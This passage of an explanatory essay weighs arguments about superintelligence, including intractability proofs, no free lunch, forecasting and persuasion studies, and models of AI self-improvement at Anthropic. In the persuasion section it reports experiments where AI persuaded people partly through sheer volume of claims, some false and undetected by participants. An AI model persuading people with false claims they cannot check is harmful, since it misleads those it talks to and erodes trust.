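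The weak point is step 3, where the proof runs M on strings and labels that may have nothing to do with people, although M was only supposed to learn human behaviour. A method that learns French from French conversations need not be able to break ciphers. Guerzhoy's *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) identified this as the central error. In the informal part of the disputed paper, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof, D can be any distribution that an efficient program can sample from. If M has to learn from all of those, the proof works, but then it concerns learning in general. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some rules are easy to apply but infeasible to learn.

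Guerzhoy also showed that the same reasoning would rule out tasks machines can already do. No step of the proof changes if "human behaviour" is replaced with "the labels in ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs. It would follow that no machine can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, which neural networks have done since 2012. It would even follow that no machine can learn to tell images of below-average brightness from brighter ones.

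A problem can be provably hard in general even though many of its instances are easy. Guerzhoy's example is satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. It is NP-complete, so nobody knows a fast method that works for every formula, but one exists for formulas whose clauses each have only two terms. To show that human behaviour is hard to learn, someone would have to show that it resembles the hard cases.

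As a partial answer, van Rooij and colleagues stress, according to Guerzhoy, that an efficient program must be able to sample from D, which rules out some of the wildest distributions. Guerzhoy replied that this condition still admits data that no human would produce. A cryptographic hash function, for example, is quick to run, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from its output to its input. A defender could point out that people can also run such functions with pencil and paper. But if the training data include their working, the rule becomes much easier to learn. If the data omit it, the task is no longer a natural one, and failing at it would no more show that a machine is unintelligent than failing to predict messages encrypted with a secret key it has never seen.

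The same mistake affects the claim that the theorem sets a minimum difficulty for the real task. Perfect data make Dr. Ingenia's problem easier than a real engineer's, but having to learn from any source of data makes her problem harder. Nobody can say that the real problem is at least as hard as hers without knowing which effect is larger. Guerzhoy did not claim to have proved the opposite. He thinks a repaired proof would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has, and would need to account for inductive bias, a learner's built-in preference for some rules over others.

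The theorem's very low standard also makes it hard to apply to existing systems. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10⁸⁰ possible 20-word replies, almost all of them gibberish. Chatbots routinely produce replies that a person might have given, so they beat chance by an enormous margin in ordinary conversation. Van Rooij and colleagues nevertheless write that present systems fail to meet the standard. They can argue that ordinary conversations are simple situations and that intractability concerns what happens as situations become more complex. That is a fair reading of the mathematics, and it means that no finite list of successes can refute the theorem. But on this reading the theorem also cannot be used to determine how complex a situation has to be before learning fails, and that point might lie beyond anything people face.

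Even a flawless version of the proof would apply only to imitating people, and a machine need not be like people to surpass them. Training with a verifier, for example, rewards right answers whether or not a human would have found them. The same objection applies to the last step of Landgrebe and Smith's argument.

### No free lunch

The older no free lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, are often cited to make a similar point. According to these theorems, all learning methods perform equally well when their results are averaged over every possible problem.

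Suppose a hidden rule labels each of three inputs, a, b and c, yes or no. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible rules. A learner sees the labels of a and b and has to guess the label of c. One learner guesses that c has the same label as b, and another guesses the opposite.

| Label of a | Label of b | Label of c | "Same as b" | "Opposite of b" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | right | wrong |
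| yes | yes | no | wrong | right |
| yes | no | yes | wrong | right |
| yes | no | no | right | wrong |
| no | yes | yes | right | wrong |
| no | yes | no | wrong | right |
| no | no | yes | wrong | right |
| no | no | no | right | wrong |

Each learner is right in four cases out of eight. No other learner could do better, because exactly two rules fit any given labels for a and b, and those two rules give c different labels. More data would not help. With 100 inputs and 99 known labels, two rules would still fit, and every learner would still be right in half the cases.

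This is true only because the average gives every rule the same weight. Suppose instead that a, b and c are temperatures in rising order, and the question is whether a block of ice melts at each. Ice that melts at one temperature also melts at every higher one, so only four rules are possible: yes-yes-yes, no-yes-yes, no-no-yes and no-no-no. The learner that guesses "same as b" is now right in three cases out of four, and its rival in one. The learners haven't changed, but the first does better because its inductive bias suits this world.

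*Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey, lists two no free lunch theorems, one for learning from labelled examples and one for optimisation, the search for the best solution to a problem. It also lists results that show "free lunches" in some settings, where one method does beat another overall. The physical world plainly has regularities that a learner can exploit, since animals could not learn anything otherwise. The learning theorem rules out a learner that would be best in every conceivable universe, but building a superintelligence in this universe does not require one.

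Both arguments draw a conclusion about our world from a much larger set of possibilities. No free lunch averages over all rules, most of which have no pattern, while van Rooij's proof considers the worst case. Her proof is stronger in one respect, because it holds even when a short, efficient program fits the data perfectly, since finding that program can still take too long. A defender of machine learning therefore has to argue that feasible training can find the structure in human behaviour, not just that the structure exists. The best evidence that training can find much of it is that it has already done so in image recognition and language, though nobody has shown this for every ability that people have.

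### Is there a scale to exceed?

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, cited the no free lunch theorem in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* as a reason to think that there is no general intelligence, only intelligence for particular kinds of problem. He described human intelligence as specialised in being human, and suggested that a human brain in an octopus's body would probably not survive long. (He argued separately that self-improvement runs into bottlenecks.) But as the example of melting ice shows, a mind can suit a great many actual problems without suiting all possible ones. People can do particle physics and write software, though they evolved without needing to do either.

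Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of the magazine *Wired*, made a related case in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, also from 2017. He argued that intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking, so no one can rank all minds along a single line. Squirrels, for example, remember where they buried thousands of nuts, which no person could do. He added that engineers always face trade-offs, so no one design can be best at everything. Riemer and Peter repeated his first point in 2026 when they denied that humans and machines are climbing a "single ladder".

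Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had already proposed a single scale in 2007. They define an agent's intelligence as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where π is the agent, μ is an environment in which it can act, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect there. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate. The weighting is also how the measure escapes no free lunch, because it does not treat all worlds as equally likely.

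The scale is coherent, but it is not the only possible one, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. In an example with three environments, whose programs are 2, 3 and 4 bits long, the weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. If one agent earns rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 in them and another earns 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0, the first scores about 0.331 and the second 0.325. If another language reversed the three lengths, the first would score about 0.181 and the second 0.400. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that the full measure has this weakness too, and they called the measure entirely subjective. Nor can anyone compute K exactly. So Legg and Hutter refute the claim that a general scale of intelligence is incoherent, but they do not give us a neutral way to tell which of two very different minds is more intelligent.

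Some comparisons come out the same however the tests are weighted. An agent that earned more than both of the others in all three environments would rank first in any language, just as an athlete who wins every event in a decathlon wins under any scoring system. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence allows this kind of comparison because it can be checked one domain at a time. Weights matter only for the few domains in which people stay ahead, and finding buried nuts is unlikely to be an important one.

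Kelly's point about trade-offs is more serious, since it would prevent a machine from being the best at every task. But trade-offs apply between designs of the same size and cost. A larger machine can be better than a smaller one at every task, and a system can also combine many specialised programs with another that chooses between them. A superintelligence would only have to be better than people at nearly everything, even if it were not the best possible machine at anything.

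*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017), by Ben Garfinkel, Miles Brundage and colleagues, parodies this style of argument by claiming to prove that no machine can ever be larger than a human being. One of its arguments is that "largeness" has no agreed meaning, since height, weight and volume can rank things differently. But a cargo ship is larger than a person by any of these measures, so a vague concept can still have clear cases. The parody does not show that superintelligence would be one of them, because measures of size usually rise together, whereas a machine can be very good at mathematics and very bad at running a shop.

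Another of the parody's arguments is that a human together with a machine will always be larger than the machine alone. Two computer scientists, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, make a similar argument seriously. Their project *AI as Normal Technology* treats AI as an innovation that spreads through society in stages, with a large gap between models and useful products. In their 2025 essay of the same name, they deny that there is any useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than "people acting with the help of AI". A person who can consult a machine can always copy its answer, so in principle the two together can never do worse than the machine. In practice, the person also has to know when to copy. Teams of people and computers once beat chess computers playing alone, but today a grandmaster who overrules a leading chess engine usually makes the move worse. Even when a person and a machine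 together do best, it may be because the machine is doing nearly all the work.

### A ceiling on forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor go further than most critics of the single scale by naming tasks where they think machines will fail to pull ahead. They accept that computers far surpass people at chess, but they argue that chance limits performance in many other tasks, and that trained people are already close to that limit. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They make the same prediction for persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

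Forecasting does have a limit of this kind. A common measure of error is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the true probability is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the first term depends on the forecaster. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a perfect forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.21, and one who says 60% can expect 0.22. It would take about 340 such questions for the perfect forecaster's lead to reach twice its standard error, a usual threshold for ruling out luck. So a better forecaster may score only slightly better, and a single tournament can easily rank the wrong competitor first.

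But the "true probability" depends on what a forecaster can find out. An election result that is 70% certain to someone who reads the newspapers may be 95% certain to someone who has read every local result. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), an essay by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes how Preseen's system read election results in Amharic on the website of Ethiopia's electoral board and searched Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. Some of the uncertainty that looked like chance came from information people had no time to collect. The competitions are beginning to show how much of the remaining error has the same cause.

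In February 2026 Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform that compares AI systems with human forecasters, reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI. It projected that AI might overtake its wider community of forecasters by April and the professionals by mid-2027. On 5 September an AI won the platform's seasonal tournament, the Metaculus Cup, for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, with humans third and fourth. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* also reported that AI systems took the top two places.

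AI did much better in this tournament than Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction would suggest. Three AI systems finished in the top five, which makes luck a less convincing explanation than it would be for a single winner. The tournament also matches part of the prediction's wording, since AI competed against skilled people on questions about real events, some of them political. One question was whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres.

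It fits the rest of their wording less well. The questions ranged beyond geopolitics, and the humans competed as individuals. The tournament also seems to reward persistence. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of the evidence, records that one bot placed 33rd in the Spring 2026 Cup, both among all 1,130 humans and among the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions. Everyone who beat it must have been among those 54, and a machine can answer that many questions without effort. *Tetlock Among the Machines* calls such placings closer to exhibition results than to strict head-to-head matches, a notable concession from someone who works with one of the competitors.

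The prediction has held up best for teams. The same review, written after the spring tournament, found that Metaculus's team of professionals had beaten the team of bots in every comparison up to then. Narayanan and Kapoor's phrase "particularly teams of humans" allows for an AI that beats individual experts but loses to a group of them.

Another dispute is whether AI has caught up with superforecasters, the small group of people whose forecasts are consistently the most accurate. In July the Forecasting Research Institute found that the best AI systems could no longer be distinguished statistically from superforecasters on its own set of questions. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, objected in *Not So Fast* that many of the questions concerned things like climate records rather than the new and poorly documented situations its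 clients ask about. It also noted that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices the model had been shown, which is strong evidence that GPT-4.5 copied them. But Hindustan Times reports that the company FutureSearch has made 6% since June on $100,000 by betting where its AI disagreed with the market price. A few months of profit at one company is weak evidence, but if the profits continued, copying could not explain them, because a system that only copies prices cannot beat the market.

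Even people who think AI has caught up on ordinary forecasting questions see a weakness in conditional ones, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock-market crash. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that researchers in the field still think AI is worse than the top superforecasters at these. Policy decisions depend on conditional forecasts, so this gap matters more than its narrow scope suggests.

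### A ceiling on persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is stronger, because it comes from controlled experiments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a written conversation with a human or an AI that argued for it, without being told which, and then rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

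| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Canvassers from a fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had good reason to try, since they were paid for about eight hours of research and had a chance of winning £1,000. They included four world champions and chose the topics themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. The debaters used more facts afterwards, but the AI still led by 4.1 points.

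When the researchers limited the AI to a debater's speed and length, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. It normally answered in less than a second with almost 300 words, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. Its advantage therefore seems to come mostly from the amount of information it delivers, which was about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

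These results are strong evidence against the idea that trained people are near the limit of what persuasion can achieve, at least in writing. The debaters were limited by how fast a person can think and type. A team that divided up the research and writing might overcome that limit, and so might debaters who could paste in prepared text, which the experiments did not allow. Narayanan and Kapoor mention teams and simple tools in their prediction, but Hackenburg and colleagues tested neither.

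A larger mismatch is that the prediction was about getting people to act against their own interest. A changed opinion of a policy is not an action, and it may suit the person's interests better than the old one. The fourth experiment came closer, because participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The professional canvassers in the experiment came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with them raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and a conversation with the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Donating costs the participant money, but a small gift to a good cause is hardly against the donor's interest in the sense that worries people about manipulation.

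The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation. Fading matters less for ruinous personal decisions than for politics, because talking someone into such a decision may take only a few minutes of influence.

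To test the prediction directly, researchers would have to persuade people to do something that really harmed them, which no ethics committee is likely to approve. They could come closer with a game in which following the persuader's advice costs the player money and benefits nobody else. If an AI was better than teams of trained people at persuading players, with stakes the players cared about, that would count against the prediction as stated.

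## Whether self-improvement speeds up or slows down

Good assumed that each new machine would quickly find the next improvement, and Chalmers thought this was the most promising step in the argument to challenge. Sceptics have since gathered a good deal of evidence that improvements get harder to find, and many of their opponents accept it. The two sides disagree about whether AI can add research effort faster than the problems get harder.

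### Improvements that get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad set out the sceptical case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), arguing that researchers find the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more effort, and that growth runs into bottlenecks and physical limits. He also noted that enormous increases in computing power have brought much smaller gains in what computers can do. In chess, for example, each doubling of computing power has added roughly the same number of rating points.

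The chess example depends on the units used to measure skill. A player with a lead of 400 rating points has odds of about ten to one at any level, so a steady rise in points is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Thorstad's point about cost does not depend on units in this way.

The best-known measurements of that effort come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. The number of transistors on a chip had doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but by the 2010s maintaining that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had at the start. The paper also found that research productivity was falling in farming and medicine.

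Falling research productivity does not rule out an explosion. Over those four decades or so, chip density doubled about 20 times while the number of researchers doubled a little more than four times, so each doubling of density needed only about a fifth of a doubling in research effort. If the chips had been doing the research, and twice the density had meant twice the effort, each doubling would have supplied far more research effort than the next one required. But people did the research, and their numbers grew for reasons other than better chips.

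In a 2017 essay, François Chollet used science as an example of a system that already improves itself, since better instruments and theories help scientists develop more of both. He judged that exponentially growing effort in science had produced only steady progress. He argued that this happens because when one part of a system improves, another becomes the bottleneck.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express a similar idea as a formula. Suppose that training a model involves two processes whose computing costs add up, and that AI can improve only one of them. If the efficiencies of the processes are A₁ and A₂, the overall efficiency A is given by

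1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If each of two processes uses one unit of resources at first and AI makes the second 100 times as efficient, the total falls from 2 units to 1.01, so overall efficiency not quite doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, because progress speeds up while AI works on the process it can improve and then stalls unless AI can improve the other as well.

In *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (2021), the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang described a form of self-improvement that stops after one step. An optimising compiler translates programs into code that runs fast. Suppose a programmer writes one and translates it with an ordinary compiler. The result produces fast code but runs slowly itself, because the ordinary compiler did not optimise it. The programmer then has it translate its own source code, which produces a version that also runs fast.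 Repeating the step brings no further improvement, and somebody has to write better source code to get a better compiler.

Chiang's compiler stops improving because its design stays the same, whereas an AI that did AI research would change the design. The example shows that a program can improve itself without causing an intelligence explosion, but not that AI research would stall as quickly. Chiang also argued that technical progress comes from whole civilisations rather than lone geniuses. This is a reason to doubt that a single machine slightly cleverer than one person would cause an explosion, but a company can run many copies of its best model. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that in August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were working on research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform.

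### A model of effort and difficulty

Whether effort outruns difficulty depends on the returns to research, r, which is how many times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of research input. Let A be the level of the software and R the research effort. Leaving out a constant, a simple model is

growth rate of A = Rʳ / A

Dividing by A represents the growing difficulty. If effort stays the same, each doubling of A halves the growth rate. Now suppose that AI does all the research, so that R rises in proportion to A. The model becomes

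growth rate of A = Aʳ / A = A^(r − 1)

At r = 1.4, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.4, or about 1.32. At r = 0.7, each doubling multiplies it by 2^(−0.3), or about 0.81. At r = 1, the extra effort exactly offsets the extra difficulty, so the growth rate stays constant.

| r | Growth rate after each doubling | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.32 times as fast | 3.9 years |
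| 1 | unchanged | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 0.81 times as fast | 30 years |

At r = 1.4, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 4.1 years, so something the model omits would have to prevent this. One candidate is delay, since developers have to train, test and deploy a new model before it can speed up their research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes this delay. Changing how fast the difficulty grows would alter the figures in the table, but the dividing line would still be at r = 1.

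Even at r = 0.7, software becomes about a thousand times as efficient in 30 years. Proving that r is below 1 would therefore rule out this kind of explosion, but not superintelligence.

### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software efficiency and research effort have grown. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability level falls to a third each year. They assume that research effort, which combines staff and compute, triples each year. This gives r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1, the dividing line between speeding up and slowing down.

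That result depends heavily on the choice of estimates. They also cite one estimate that efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year in the initial training of the largest models, and another that it improves 10-fold a year across the whole development process. If effort triples each year, the first implies an r of about 0.83 and the second about 2.1. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation, used a similarly wide range for r in a 2025 model, from 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2.

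The growth of research effort is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If that share is now large, effort is growing much faster than in the historical figures, and the same software progress implies a lower r. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much laboratories spend on running AI for research.

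### The compute bottleneck

The model above assumes that better software can supply all the research effort. But AI researchers also need chips to run experiments, and better software doesn't produce more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

Economists describe research that needs two inputs with a production function such as

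R = (½Lᵖ + ½Kᵖ)^(1/p), with p = ρ

where L is research labour, human or artificial, K is compute for experiments, and ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. The two halves give the inputs equal weight. Start with L and K both at 1, so that output R is also 1. When ρ = −1, the formula simplifies to

R = 2 / (1/L + 1/K)

If compute stays at 1, ten times the labour raises output to 1.82, and a thousand times raises it to 1.998. No amount of labour can more than double output. But this limit depends heavily on ρ. At ρ = −0.2 it is 32 times the original output, and at ρ = 0 or above there is no limit.

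Limited compute reduces the gains from extra labour long before output reaches its limit. At the starting point, 1% more labour with the same compute raises output by only about 0.5%. An r of 1.4, measured while both inputs were growing, therefore acts like an r of 0.7 once compute stops growing, which implies a slowdown rather than an explosion.

The usual reply is that AI researchers would look for methods that need less compute, such as running smaller experiments or stopping unpromising ones early. More efficient software would also let them run more experiments on the same chips, twice as many if it halved the compute needed to train a test model. Effective compute for experiments would then grow along with labour, and the limit would disappear. But this works only if researchers can predict from small experiments what will happen in large models. If they have to test an idea at full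 scale, better software gives them a better model for the same compute, but doesn't let them run more full-scale tests.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from leading laboratories to try to measure how far labour and compute can replace each other. When they treated all research compute alike, the two inputs seemed to replace each other easily, but labour could hardly replace compute if they assumed that experiments must grow with the largest models. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote Cunningham's paper, which calls their findings inconclusive.

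Other evidence favours a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025), which found that better algorithms for initial training had raised efficiency by about 1.5 times a year in small models but 2.5 times a year in the largest. To show what this could mean, Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability C depends on algorithms A and training compute T:

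C = min(A, T) × T

With compute fixed, better algorithms raise C only until A reaches T, after which C stays at T². They also point out that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large models because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, researchers would look for other kinds of improvement, and we can't tell from the historical record how many they would find.

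The time needed to run tests can also limit self-improvement. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) simulated agents that choose which hypotheses to test. A perfect agent always chooses a productive one, while an ordinary agent does so a tenth of the time and otherwise picks at random. The perfect agent can be at most ten times as fast as the ordinary one, however rare productive hypotheses are. When each test took 100 times as long, the perfect agent needed 902 units of time instead of 9.4. But these limits follow from Luuk's assumption that intelligence improves only the choice of test. A cleverer researcher might also design faster tests or learn more from each one. Luuk accepts that the bottleneck is weaker in purely digital fields. AI research is mostly digital, although long training runs still make some tests slow.

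### How much of the work AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The figure uses research institute Epoch AI's scale, which runs from 0, for no AI involvement, to 5, for AI working without human involvement. "Leads" is level 4, where AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, meaning AI did at least large parts of it under close direction, but none was at level 5.

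Mint reports that Anthropic based the ratings on Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. The ratings measure who does the work, so even accurate ones would not show how much faster it gets done.

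The same is true of the more widely discussed figure that Claude writes over 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its products and systems. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours: 40 to write code, 30 to wait for experiments, and 30 to decide what to try and check the results. If AI writes all the code instantly, the project still takes 60 hours, so it is only 1.67 times as fast. If people then need ten more hours to check the AI's code, the project is only 1.43 times as fast.

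This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the gain from speeding up the rest. Anthropic said it had run into this limit when human code review became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but this may overstate the gain, because some of that code may not have been worth writing when people had to write it themselves.

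Later figures from Anthropic suggest that human attention is still scarce. Its AI agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. The share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. The waiting suggests that adding more agents would help less than proportionally, though it doesn't show that agents are unproductive, because a person running several loses little when one is idle.

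Asking employees how much faster they work with AI is more direct, but people judge this badly. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, timed experienced programmers working with and without AI. They took 19% longer with it but believed it had made them about 20% faster. In May 2026 METR reviewed an Anthropic report that relied partly on a staff survey. It found that the survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

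### Whether progress has doubled

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI capabilities must be improving, or about to improve, twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The use of AI in research, rather than growth in compute or other inputs, must also be a plausible cause of the speedup.

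In August Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research but that it did not yet believe the speed had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). That statement is now out of date, though sceptics could fairly cite it as evidence against claims of runaway progress.

METR examined internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was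 not the reason. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty, as Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports.

Staff who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. If progress has only about doubled, people's reports of their own speed are a poor guide to the pace of research.

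In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July. In November Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has already met that threshold.

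She may be right, but METR's figures are too uncertain to show it. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values below 2. The policy's baseline is also the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI helped much, and METR warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The increase would be smaller if measured against a faster period. The index mostly covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said "it's hard to say exactly how much", in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

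Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions as a way to avoid giving other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. The case for acceleration also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who finds METR's conclusion convincing, concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could also fit one sudden jump in the spring, with progress otherwise unchanged.

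The claim about causes is the hardest to verify, because progress can speed up without AI doing more of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Anthropic itself wrote in its June essay *When AI Builds Itself* that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development. METR had better evidence than benchmarks, but readers have to trust its judgement of what that evidence showed.

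### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

Even if AI has doubled the pace of progress, an explosion need not follow. In the model above, adding AI researchers raises effort and so speeds up progress at first, whatever the value of r. But if r is 0.7, growth then slows with each doubling. According to the subtitle of Cotra's essay, naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year "if acceleration compounds", but sceptics dispute that condition.

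Cunningham and colleagues tested the condition with rough figures in September. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without growth in staff, compute or other outside inputs. Each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch index. With r = 1, progress holds a steady pace if those 4.5 points double research effort, which is roughly 15% more effort per point. A larger increase per point would make progress accelerate.

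Cunningham and colleagues compared this with what had happened since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent. Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, scored 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff had reported working four times as fast with AI. If AI gave no speed-up at the start of the period, each point corresponds to a further speed-up of about 9%. They concluded that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it appeared to be getting stronger.

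Their conclusion is sensitive to r. An r of 2.1, which follows from the highest estimate of software progress they cite, would lower the requirement from 15% to about 7%, so a gain of 9% a point would be enough. But they think the fourfold speed-up is very likely an overestimate. If the true figure was twofold, the gain was about 4% a point, which is below both requirements. The newer survey answers could suggest stronger feedback. The reported 12-fold gain was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If effort really doubled, and the newer model was less than about 4.5 points better, the feedback would have exceeded the 15% requirement. That calculation relies on informal Slack polls, so it is a reason to measure the effect properly rather than evidence that an explosion has begun.

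METR saw no significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress, but Anthropic redacted the details. Cunningham, who works at METR, and his colleagues think acceleration is more likely in narrow capabilities than in broad ones. AI might rapidly improve the algorithms for work that a program can check, such as coding and mathematics, but improve slowly at messier tasks. A company could then have self-sustaining progress on its benchmarks without approaching superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

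Evidence from less tidy research supports this distinction. In *Where's the 'Intelligence Explosion'?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam found no clear upward trend in how OpenAI's models performed on the company's real research tasks. He wrote before METR's report, and results on one company's tasks cannot rule out faster progress at another.

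## Whether a system can judge its own improvements

Coding and mathematics suit self-improvement because a program can often check whether an answer is right. Many sceptics argue that self-improvement cannot work without such a check, because an AI that cannot tell a better version of itself from a worse one has no basis for keeping the better one.

The evaluator, which may be a test suite, a person or the AI itself, scores each proposed change. Suppose that 5% of the changes an AI proposes to itself are improvements and the rest make it worse. An evaluator that accepts 90% of the good changes and 10% of the bad ones accepts about two bad changes for every good one. If it accepts only 1% of the bad ones, it accepts nearly five good changes for every bad one. When good and bad changes have effects of about the same size, the AI gets worse on average with the first evaluator and better with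 the second, even though the proposed changes are the same.

### What the theorems rule out

Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it behaves in a certain way, unless all programs behave in that way or none do. "Plays better chess than program Q" is an example:

1. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program plays better chess than Q.
2. Take any program H, and write a new program that first runs H and then plays like a champion.
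3. If H stops, the new program plays better than Q. If H runs for ever, the new program never makes a move.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether H stops. Turing proved that no program can work this out for every H, so the checker cannot exist.

A system can improve itself even if its evaluator misjudges some programs. For example, the evaluator can reject any program that fails to move within a minute. It will sometimes reject a good program, which slows improvement but does not prevent it. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang evidently see no conflict between undecidability and self-improvement, since their paper *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the undecidability of improvement among the properties of the self-improving programs they construct.

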